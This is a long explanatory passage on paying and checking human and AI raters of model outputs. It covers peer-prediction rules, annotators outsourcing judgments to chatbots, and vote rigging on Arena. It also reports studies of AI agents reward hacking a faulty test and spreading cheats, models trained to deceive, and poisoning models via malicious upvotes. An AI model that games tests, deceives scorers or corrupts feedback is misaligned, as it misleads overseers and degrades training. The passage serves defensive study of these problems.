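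Other judgments are more stable. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a five-point scale to rate pairs of answers on form, on meaning and overall. When they saw the same pairs much later in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. A designer should therefore measure δ for the actual task, using people known to be paying attention.

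Even with δ at 0.64, repeats are good value. On pairs where people split 70 to 30, one repeat is as informative about an attentive annotator as nearly six expert verdicts. Where 90% agree, it takes almost five repeats to match one expert verdict, but those repeats cost under $3 in annotator time, compared with $10 for the verdict.

### Paying by the share of checks passed

Liu and colleagues then ask how much a company loses because it can't observe attention directly. In their model, annotators dislike risk, so when luck affects their pay, the company has to pay them extra to accept the job. More checks reduce the role of luck.

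With n checks, paying a bonus for passing a cutoff leaves a loss that shrinks as 1/√(n log n), the same slow rate as with gold questions. Paying in proportion to the share of checks passed leaves a loss that shrinks as 1/n, a rate that provably no other contract can beat. Going from 50 checks to 500 therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about four with a bonus and ten with proportional pay. If annotators didn't mind risk, proportional pay would reach the ideal with any number of checks.

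These results show how quickly the loss shrinks but not its size, which depends heavily on δ. With proportional pay and annotators who attend to 90% of items, the company needs about 30 times as many repeats to get the loss equally low when δ is 0.64 as when it is 0.02.

### Consistent without reading

A larger problem is that careless annotators in the model answer at random. Real ones may follow a rule, which makes it easy to give the same answer when an item is repeated.

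The table shows how four annotators would do on repeats that swap the positions of the two drafts, and how often their choices among three drafts would form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. These cycles look like another sign of carelessness. The careful annotator has an 80% chance of picking the draft they would prefer on reflection, and their errors are independent.

| Annotator | Same choice on a repeat | Choices form a cycle |
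|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 68% | 16% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the left draft | 0% | 25% |
| Always picks the longer draft | 100% | 0% |

Swapping the positions exposes an annotator who always picks the left draft. But an annotator who always picks the longer draft, or who keeps notes on earlier answers, would look better than a careful one on both tests. Some studies, including *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, also show pairs of identical drafts to see whether annotators notice. An annotator who looks only at length would pass this check too, because identical drafts are equally long.

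Paying raters for consistency makes the shortcut of picking the longer draft more attractive. If each matching repeat earns a bonus, careful reading raises the chance of getting it by 18 percentage points over coin flipping, while picking the longer draft raises it by 50 points and takes no effort. A larger bonus widens the gap in expected pay. A company can use repeats to find coin flippers and see which items people waver on, but it shouldn't base pay on them alone.

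The designer can catch rule followers by changing the cue between the two showings. For example, an editor could reword both drafts so that the shorter one becomes the longer one, without changing the content. An annotator who follows length will then reverse almost every choice. Careful annotators who like brevity will reverse some choices too, so the designer should look for people who reverse far more often than others. A few gold questions on which the longer answer is plainly wrong would help confirm that these people are judging by length.

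### Using comparisons that fit together

Peer-prediction rules usually assume that items are unrelated, but comparisons of several answers to the same request are related. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on this relationship.

Suppose an annotator prefers draft A to draft B. This suggests that B is weak, so someone else who compares C with B will probably choose C. It also suggests that A is strong, so a third person who compares C with A will probably not choose C. If each answer counts as 1 for the first draft named and −1 for the second, the annotator earns

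s(A, B) × s(C, B) − s(A, B) × s(C, A).

This comes to 2, 0 or −2 points. If all three people are careful and pick the better draft 80% of the time, the annotator's answer matches the C–B answer 56% of the time and the C–A answer 44% of the time. The annotator then averages 0.24 points, so a point must be worth more than $2.50 to cover $0.60 of effort. An annotator who always chooses whichever draft is named first averages zero.

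Chen and colleagues prove that answering honestly is an equilibrium and pays at least as much as any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. Each person has to judge only one pair, which would suit product users who vote once and leave. But the company would still need a third answer to each request and other people willing to judge it.

The proof assumes that if most people prefer A to B and B to C, an even larger majority prefers A to C. Chen and colleagues show how the rule can fail when this doesn't hold. If 90% of people prefer the better of two neighboring drafts but only 60% prefer the best to the worst, an honest annotator loses 0.21 points on average.

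It also assumes that annotators have similar tastes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can score higher by misreporting when opinions are strongly divided. If the 70% and 30% groups from before compare a short, a medium and a long answer, an annotator who likes detail loses 0.27 points on average by being honest and gains 0.27 on average by pretending to like brevity.

Their main test used 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% would have earned a positive amount for their true preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The researchers had picked people likely to have similar tastes, women aged 30 to 49 who mostly grew up in the same part of Japan, yet up to a quarter still would have earned nothing or lost money by telling the truth. (They report that the rule also held up in less uniform groups.)

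The model leaves out effort, and length is a serious problem here too. Judgments based on length are always consistent with each other, so annotators who all choose the longer draft average 0.67 points, nearly three times what careful annotators earn.

### Ranking several answers

A later design has annotators rank several answers and pays them for each pair they put in the same order as another annotator. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains why paying for agreement is safer here than with labels such as "works" and "fails", where annotators have a reason to hide rare faults. When two answers appear in random order, each is equally likely to be the better one before an annotator reads them, so even a slight preference for one makes it the best guess of what the other annotator will choose.

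Under their assumptions, the rule meets the stronger standard that Zhang and colleagues set, so answering honestly is also the best strategy for an annotator who only wants to clear a cutoff. Annotators could still agree to submit the same fixed ranking, such as the order on the screen, but shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each person prevents this. In simulations, the payment responded more strongly to the quality of an annotator's judgments than six other scoring methods did.

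Chen and colleagues let annotators differ in accuracy but assume that they all imperfectly observe the same underlying order, so the rule still underpays people with minority tastes. They also say that it works less well when annotators share a low-effort signal, as when reviewers rank papers by the authors' universities. Answer length can be another such signal, since shuffling the answers doesn't hide which is longer.

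In 2025, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, proposed a design for pairwise feedback called Acyclic Peer Agreement. They want it to have three properties:

- *Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility*: judging by the name, raters who ignore the items should not be in equilibrium.
- *ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility*: a form of the usual requirement that honesty be an equilibrium.
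- *Effort competitiveness*: presumably, making an effort should pay at least as well as not making one.

They hoped to prove these properties for the new design but had not yet proved any, and no later version with proofs seems to have appeared. Waggoner and Chen proved that no payment based only on raters' pairwise choices can fully achieve the first property, so the design would have to use other information or exclude only certain kinds of uninformed behavior. If the design also checks for cycles, as its name suggests, annotators who choose by length will pass that check.

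### Scoring written comments

Written comments can show that an annotator read an answer, even if other annotators disagree with their verdict. For example, one annotator might write that the paragraph on the history of a recipe is a waste of time, while another calls it the best part. Their votes conflict, but each comment makes the other easier to predict because both annotators noticed the same paragraph.

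*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores comments in this way. A language model estimates how likely one reviewer's text is given another's, and a reviewer earns more when their text makes the other reviewer's easier to predict. The language model provides the knowledge that Miller and colleagues' rule required the designer to have.

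A review could score well by repeating what the paper is about, since other reviews mention it too. A second version counts only what a review adds to a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract. Suppose an annotator's colleague criticizes a draft for accepting unchecked input. A language model might predict that criticism with 1% probability after reading the task description, and 20% after also reading the annotator's comment that outsiders could get into the database. With a logarithmic score, the comment earns ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3 points. "Clear code, but could use more tests" would earn almost nothing. Before scoring, a language model rewrites and summarizes the reviews so that reviewers don't gain from writing in a similar style.

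Lu and colleagues tested both versions on peer reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score, and replacing it with one by GPT-3.5 lowered it further. The version that accounts for the abstract penalized the AI reviews more than the basic version did. Removing information from a review also lowered scores under the basic version, both for these reviews and for Yelp restaurant reviews.

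These are differences in averages, so they don't show that the score is precise enough to set one person's pay. The AI reviews also came from models that are far out of date. Lu and colleagues replaced only one review at a time, and the review it had to predict was still written by a person, so the test doesn't show what happens when several reviewers take the same shortcut.

As with other peer scores, an annotator who finds a problem nobody else noticed may earn little for it, because the comment doesn't help predict what the others wrote.

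### When there is no preference to report

All these rules assume that the rater has a preference and needs a reason to report it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have no preference. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of AI answers, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale.

The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person rated the same answer to the same prompt twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 57% of the cases and had formed one on the spot in 32%. One person gave a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" a score of 87 and then 54, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't show how often raters in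 general lack an opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the wording and the type of content. This suggests that inattention, which better incentives would reduce, isn't the full explanation. The evidence is only partial, because someone can pass a few checks and still skim the rest. A bonus for consistency wouldn't show whether inattention was the cause either, because a person with no opinion about "Hi there!" could earn it by always answering 50.

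Others may have lacked knowledge rather than an opinion. In another dataset, one person gave a harm score of 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. That person may not have recognized the second request as dangerous, which a one-line explanation could fix.

Wavering can also be treated as a weak preference. Someone who chooses A over B three times out of four leans toward A, and a reward model can learn from that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the person is weighing real considerations, but not when the choice depends on wording or position. Errors also may not average out. In their data on harmful prompts, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Dropping the less consistent raters would reduce noise but also raise the average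 harm score, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this produces a better reward model.

Consistency can also hide a misunderstanding. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will answer repeated items consistently while judging different qualities. A designer can detect this by asking a few raters to explain their choices, and fix it by defining the word.

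Letting people answer "no preference" keeps some empty opinions out of the data. It also lets lazy raters avoid comparing the answers, so the designer should include some pairs with a clear difference and check who still chooses it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs where someone called one answer much better. This makes the labels more reliable but discards the close comparisons, which may be the ones a developer most needs help with.

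In a product, a user who doesn't care which of two poems they get loses nothing by choosing either one. If such users all choose the longer poem because it looks like more work went into it, the developer will conclude that people like long poems.

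## When the rater uses a language model or is one

Before chatbots, an annotator who hadn't read two drafts could pick the longer one but would have struggled to explain the choice. Now they can paste both drafts into a chatbot and get a verdict with plausible reasons, so written comments are weaker evidence that the annotator read the drafts. If this takes 15 seconds, it uses about $0.08 of their time, compared with $0.60 for a careful comparison.

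Annotators who ask the same chatbot will mostly give the same answer, even if they have never communicated. A designer can stop annotators from using length to agree by pairing drafts of equal length, but can't hide the chatbot's opinion in the same way.

### How many raters use AI

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model when paid to summarize texts. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and privacy, and suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected people who copied questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. The 84% figure comes from only 49 responses, and 41% of those came from closely related internet addresses, so a few people with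 many accounts may have inflated it.

Only 67% of suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a paragraph in the survey, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin found that every chatbot they tried got it right, so they think some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly on the rest. Choosing between two drafts also takes only a click, so an annotator could choose at random and have a chatbot write the reasons.

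AI agents can complete a whole task in a web browser. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that evaded standard checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey's checks doesn't show that an agent could keep an account on a platform that verifies identities and tracks behavior over time. (One of them works for Prolific.)

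Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on several agents, on 211 people in person and on participants from seven platforms. Five tests flagged many agents and very few people, and the conventional attention check was not among them. The five included checks of typing patterns, instructions in transparent text that only an AI would read, and a question designed to reveal superhuman abilities. The share of participants flagged by at least one of the five was 2.4% in person, 6% on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

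One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, was never caught. Running it cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1, so using it there would lose money. The cost is less of a deterrent in skilled annotation, where a batch of work can pay far more. The tests may also miss people who do the task themselves and ask a chatbot only for its verdict.

There are reports that contractors who rate AI answers professionally use AI to do it, but there are no measured rates. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for this. Benja (2026), in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, summarizes a New Scientist investigation that found many paid AI trainers use chatbots against company rules.

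Asking people not to use AI is easy but unreliable. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which up to 24% of workers used it anyway. When Xu and Malkin asked this of participants on Prolific, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, which could be chance. They also blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, and 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

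### Rewarding agreement beyond the chatbot's answer

The designer can ask the chatbot too. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use this to adapt correlated agreement, the rule that subtracts the matches raters would get by chance. For annotators who mark drafts "works" or "fails", their version has four steps:

1. The designer has a chatbot judge the drafts and sorts them into two groups by its answer.
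2. An annotator earns a point for matching a partner on a draft that both judged.
3. The designer picks another draft from the same group that the partner judged. The annotator loses a point if their answer on the original draft matches the partner's answer on this one.
4. The designer averages the results within each group, then combines the groups according to their size.

When there are more than two possible answers, the designer uses the usual method to work out which pairs of answers count as matches, but applies it to each group separately.

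Two annotators who copy that chatbot's answers give the same answer for every draft in a group, so they agree as often on different drafts as on the same one and score 0. If the chatbot answers "works" half the time and its answers are unrelated to quality, sorting the drafts leaves careful annotators' score at 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

A chatbot that is right 80% of the time leaves less to reward. Suppose its errors are independent of the annotators' errors. Careful annotators then say "works" for 68% of the drafts it approved, so they match on different drafts from that group 0.68² + 0.32², or 56.5% of the time. Their score falls to 0.68 − 0.565, or about 0.115. The same happens in the other group. A point must be worth more to cover $0.60 of effort:

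| Chatbot's accuracy | Score for careful work | A point must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | $3.33 |
| 80% | 0.115 | $5.21 |
| 90% | 0.065 | $9.26 |
| 99% | 0.007 | $84 |

The rule therefore becomes expensive as human judgment adds less to what the chatbot already provides. It can also start to reward shared mistakes. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that if AI is much better than people, the agreement that remains may no longer reflect the truth. For example, if the chatbot is always right, annotators within a group can still agree only on their mistakes.

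### When copies differ

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so the answers annotators copy from it won't always match the ones the designer gets. Suppose it rates some drafts higher for reasons unrelated to quality, but has a 10% chance of giving the opposite answer each time someone asks. Two annotators who copy it match on 82% of shared drafts and on about 70% of different drafts from the same group, which earns them 0.115 points.

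This is less than the 0.18 for careful work, but copying is much cheaper. At $5 a point, careful annotators keep $0.30 per draft and copiers keep about $0.50. Careful work earns everyone more than copying only if a point is worth more than about $8.10. The designer can reduce this problem by asking the chatbot several times and sorting the drafts by its most common answer.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues checked how much agreement remains in practice. They used 3,459 social media comments that workers had labeled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. GPT-4 and four weaker language models judged each item three times. When items were grouped by one of a model's answers, its other two answers still agreed with each other and with people's labels more than chance would predict.

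The rule can tolerate answers copied from a language model if, within the same group, careful people's answers agree with one another more than copied answers agree with people's answers or with other copied answers. This was generally true when the designer used the same model as the cheaters, but often less so with a different one. A designer who doesn't know which model raters use can calculate the score with each likely model and keep the lowest.

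The detection test replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheaters who copied a model, answered at random, or mostly gave the most common label. On the comparisons of AI answers, a random real annotator outscored a random cheater 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% under ordinary correlated agreement. On the social media comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points. Having a model answer half the items was usually enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement.

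An 85% rate is good enough for deciding whose work to review, but not for dismissing anyone. The real annotators may have included some cheaters, and all five models are now old. Newer models may agree with people more closely, which would make it harder for the rule to tell them apart.

### Why blending escapes detection

The rule works against annotators who judge some drafts carefully and copy the chatbot on the rest, but not always against those who combine their own judgment with the chatbot's output on the same draft.

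Suppose the annotators' chatbot marks 5% of drafts "fails" because of an unusual coding style unrelated to quality, and approves the rest. The designer's chatbot doesn't do this. Annotators who copy their chatbot's verdicts score only 0.095. But if two annotators read every draft and report "fails" whenever they think it fails or their chatbot marks it so, they score about 0.195, more than the 0.18 for honest work, because they now agree about style as well as quality.

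Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove that such strategies can beat honesty whenever the annotators' chatbots share something that the designer's sample misses. They consider these strategies impractical because the annotator still has to do all the work. But an annotator could save work with a similar blend, by reading the chatbot's verdict first and overruling it only when something looks obviously wrong. Many people would do this without thinking of it as cheating, and finding out how much they had missed would require trusted verdicts.

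### When AI help is acceptable

Forbidding annotators from using a chatbot can make sense even if it judges some drafts better than they do. The designer can get the chatbot's verdict directly for much less than an annotator's wage, and pays annotators for evidence that the chatbot doesn't already provide.

Suppose three annotators judge a draft carefully, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three copy the same chatbot's answers, and the chatbot is right 85% of the time, each annotator becomes more accurate but the accuracy of the majority vote falls to 85%. Because the three now agree on every draft, the designer may also conclude that their answers are especially reliable.

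The damage can be greater when the feedback is about preferences. If every annotator asks a chatbot that correctly predicts what most people prefer, minority tastes disappear from the data, just as they do when pay depends on agreement. Training a model on its own verdicts will mostly reinforce its existing preferences.

Some questions also require an experience that no model has had. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out that an AI agent can answer a survey about shampoo fluently but has never used shampoo. Likewise, a beginner can report whether an explanation confused them, which a chatbot can only predict.

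How annotators should be allowed to use AI depends on what the designer wants to learn. For questions with a right answer, such as whether a program has a security hole, annotators can use AI to search for faults as long as they demonstrate any they find. For preferences, they can use it to translate a text or look up a term, but not to choose. When both kinds of evidence are useful, the designer can record the annotator's own verdict first, then show the chatbot's and record any change. This lets the annotator correct mistakes without losing the original judgment, though it can't stop someone from asking another chatbot beforehand.

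In embedded feedback, users gain nothing by pretending that a choice was their own, but they may still delegate it. If a programmer lets an AI agent choose between two drafts, the recorded choice reflects the agent's preference. The developer should label such choices separately.

### Letting models score one another

Developers also use models as raters, most simply by having one judge another's answers. That becomes risky when the judge is weaker than the model it is judging and easy to fool. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction instead, with three roles. A *source* and a *target* each answer the same question, and an *expert*, which can be a much smaller model, estimates how likely the target's answer is with and without seeing the source's. The source earns

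log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Lu and colleagues scored written reviews in much the same way. Here, every model is used in turn as source and as target, while the experts are separate.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, everyone answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives them a higher expected score. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium with enough models, but the number required can be large. Suppose there are four possible answers, one answer can change another's probability by a factor of at most 7.4, and different models' probabilities differ by at most the same factor. Under their formula, being 95% sure that a model can gain at most half a point by lying requires about 570 experts and as many models answering. Their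 experiments used far fewer, so the results depend on the method working better than the proof guarantees.

In the training experiment, four copies of a model with 8 billion parameters answered questions in 85 subjects, and one of the four had instructions to deceive. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored their answers. Qiu and colleagues then took a model they had trained on deceptive answers and taught it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, which restored most of the accuracy it had lost. Training on the direct verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

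The method also detected deception better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert who can't solve a problem alone relies more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more.

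Detecting deception is easier than finding the correct answer. The correlation between a model's score and whether its answer was correct was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so peer prediction with the larger expert tended to reward wrong answers. A direct judge of the larger size reached 0.24. Average scores followed accuracy closely in mathematics and biology and hardly at all in the humanities, and in general knowledge they tended to fall as accuracy rose. A developer should therefore test an expert on questions with known answers in each subject before using its scores on other questions.

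### When most of the models are wrong

Raters can be rewarded for shared mistakes here too. If three of four models learned the same false claim from similar training data, their answers help predict one another, while the fourth model's correct answer may not help predict any of theirs. Using models from different developers reduces this risk only if those models don't make the same mistakes.

Deliberate deception causes a similar problem. When the expert had 7 billion parameters, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half the group. With a smaller expert, honest models still scored higher in an evenly split group, but results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. The proofs cover only a model that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

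An honest majority of models may start cheating if they can see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. But in teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

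Rejecting cheats wasn't enough to stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no agent saw labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Rating tasks may be less tempting to cheat on than these coding tasks, because a rater can usually earn something honestly, whereas no program could pass the faulty test without cheating. The results also depended heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

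Still, AI raters who could see a shared record of judgments and scores would learn which shortcuts score well, much as candy players learned from one another's claims. If enough of them copied a shortcut, peer scoring could start to reward it. As with human raters, the designer can make this harder by hiding each rater's answers and scores from the others.

Starting a new conversation for each item should also help. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

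If AI raters have to work together, the designer should mark a judgment as accepted only after a trusted check. A warning from an honest agent cut cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but 82% of agents still cheated after the same warning when the record said the cheat had been accepted.

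## Voters and users who want a particular result

Bonuses can get a lazy rater to work harder, but they have little effect on someone who gains from a particular result, such as an employee voting for their own company's model.

### Ranking models by public vote

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the names. This is embedded feedback when visitors come with a real question. But they can read both answers however they vote, so they lose nothing by voting carelessly or dishonestly.

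A high rank is good advertising, and people also bet on the results. Polymarket's *Will xAI have the best AI model on October 31*, a 2025 betting market decided by Arena's scores, attracted about $240,000 in trades.

The main defense is to hide the models' names, which works only if voters can't recognize the models. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models and found that, with suitable prompts, simple statistics about the words in an answer could usually identify a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. The companies that make the models have the most to gain from manipulating votes, and they can recognize their own models even more easily because they know the training data and can keep records of the output.

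Huang and colleagues then added dishonest votes to a copy of Arena's records of about 1.7 million real votes. Moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model there took 3,127. But Arena chooses which models appear, so an attacker would have to go through about 45,000 comparisons to cast those 696 votes.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker can also use comparisons in which the favored model doesn't appear. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate all the scores together, so each vote affects every model. If model C is just behind model B, a vote for A over B can lower B's score enough to put C ahead. In their simulations, hundreds of votes were enough to raise a model's rank. That figure counts every comparison the attacker sees, so the corresponding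 figure above is the 45,000, not the 696. However, the attacker has to recognize all the models, not just one.

### How Arena protects its ranking

Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's operators, who at the time knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and it discarded votes when an answer mentioned a model's name. The operators were adding logins and reCAPTCHA.

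Huang and colleagues estimate that if Arena had no defenses, an attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for learning to recognize the model. If Arena ignored votes on prompts it had seen before, the attacker would have to prepare for each new prompt, at about $2.20 each, or $99,000 for 45,000 comparisons. This defense would not stop a company that can identify its own model by any answer it gives.

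The researchers also tested a way to detect dishonest voters by comparing their choices with those of ordinary users. It detected simulated attackers who voted at random whenever their favored model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking instead. Publishing a slightly altered ranking made the second group detectable too, but it also gave everyone else a less accurate ranking.

Arena currently counts only votes cast while the models' names are hidden, but people can vote as often as they like, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. If a company tested the model on the site before release, its score remains preliminary until enough new votes come in.

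New models' scores are the easiest to inflate. Suppose a model has won half of its 1,000 votes against average opponents, and an attacker adds 100 wins. On the usual Elo scale, its score rises by about 32 points. If it had 50,000 earlier votes, the same 100 wins would add less than one point. Arena may also show new models more often, which gives attackers more chances to vote on them.

### Upvoting false answers

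Users can also try to change what a model says. *FDI* (2024) showed that malicious users could attack code-generation systems through the feedback they give. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user with no special access who got a small model to make a false statement some of the time and upvoted that statement whenever it appeared.

After training on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker, the model chose a false description of an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5%. In a test with fake financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. The ordinary ratings were about other subjects, so they did little to cancel out the malicious ones.

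The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, the false facts appeared in only 16% of answers. It was easier to get the model to write insecure code, which appeared in 60% of its solutions after only 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new falsehood. With another common training method, the model chose the false description only about 11% of the time. The experiments also used small open models without the safeguards that a commercial product may have.

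A developer can't rely on honest users to outnumber a few malicious ones, so it should limit how many ratings each user contributes to training. It also makes sense to leave out ratings of answers that the user's own prompt dictated.

Meta faced a similar problem in 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Meta's researchers compared ways of separating helpful users from trolls and found that judging users by their behavior across many messages worked better than judging each message separately.

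### Why averages reward exaggeration

Raters who mean no harm can also distort the result by exaggerating what they want. Suppose a developer asks five people how detailed a model's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and uses the average. They want 2, 3, 4, 4 and 7, which average 4. If the person who wants 7 says 10, the average rises to 4.6, which is closer to 7. If the developer uses the median, the result is 4 in both cases.

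Raters who compare two answers can exaggerate too. Someone who prefers the detailed answer 70% of the time can choose it 95% of the time, which raises the score gap fitted to their votes from 0.85 to 2.94.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), calls a training method *strategyproof* if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters report. They show that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result of one such method almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about a quality that doesn't matter to anyone.

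A training method is strategyproof if raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, produce a model that gives people only 1/k of the average benefit they could have had. Their proof treats training as an election and uses a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. If a developer follows one rater out of 100 and the other 99 want the opposite, almost everyone gets a bad model. The loss is smaller when raters mostly agree.

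They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values each quality of an answer, such as detail or politeness, and takes the median for each quality. It then chooses a model that does well even under cautious estimates. If each rater judges four times as many pairs, the most anyone can gain by lying is halved.

The guarantee holds only if the developer can adjust each quality without affecting the others, which is often unrealistic. For example, adding detail usually makes an answer longer. The method also needs many judgments from each rater, and few users of a product provide that many. A median also limits the effect of exaggerated ratings but not of extra accounts. If the person who wanted a 7 opens four more accounts and enters 7 on each, the median rises from 4 to 7.

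### Learning which raters to trust

A developer can also give more weight to raters who have been accurate in the past. In a 2024 design by Hao and Duan, which Kleine Buening and colleagues describe, raters give feedback one after another and the system combines it in a weighted average. The system gradually identifies the most accurate rater and adjusts the weights so that raters benefit from reporting honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that the design assumes raters want to influence the estimated scores, when they care about how the final model behaves.

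Accuracy is also a poor way to detect an attacker who rarely lies. On Arena, if 696 votes take 45,000 comparisons, the favored model appears in about one of every 65. Suppose honest voters match a trusted verdict 80% of the time. An attacker who always chooses the favored model, and votes honestly when it doesn't appear, is right about half the time on the favored model's comparisons and 80% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is 79.5%, so their votes would keep almost their full weight. To catch them, the developer would have to check each voter's accuracy separately for each model, and few people vote often enough for that.

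### Support from people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, contributors write short notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The system considers who supports a note as well as how many people do. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X publishes a note only if it has support from both political camps.

The system predicts each rating with the formula

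rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ measures how generous the rater usually is, and iₙ measures how helpful the note is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the system works out from people's past ratings and which in practice mostly corresponds to political left and right. If a note appeals to only one side, the last term accounts for that support and iₙ stays low. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that X publishes a note when iₙ reaches 0.40 and rates it unhelpful at −0.08 or below.

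Suppose 80% of raters are on the left and 20% are on the right. One note pleases 90% of raters on the left but 10% of those on the right, while another pleases 70% of each side. The first note wins a simple vote by 74% to 70%. But at the midpoint between the two camps, the first note has 50% support and the second has 70%, so the second gets the higher iₙ.

One person can fake this kind of agreement with accounts whose past ratings make them look like opponents. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated this on X's published data in *Gaming Consensus*. Fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores past the threshold, but none of those scoring below −0.05. They estimate that ten ratings would cost $30.50, nearly all of it for phone plans to verify ten accounts.

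These figures are for the core formula alone. X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, and checks whether a note's score holds up without the most active 0.1% of raters. Selvam and colleagues added another defense, which recalculates the score using only ratings that X itself asked contributors for. If this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, X doesn't publish the note. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. (Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but are not independent.)

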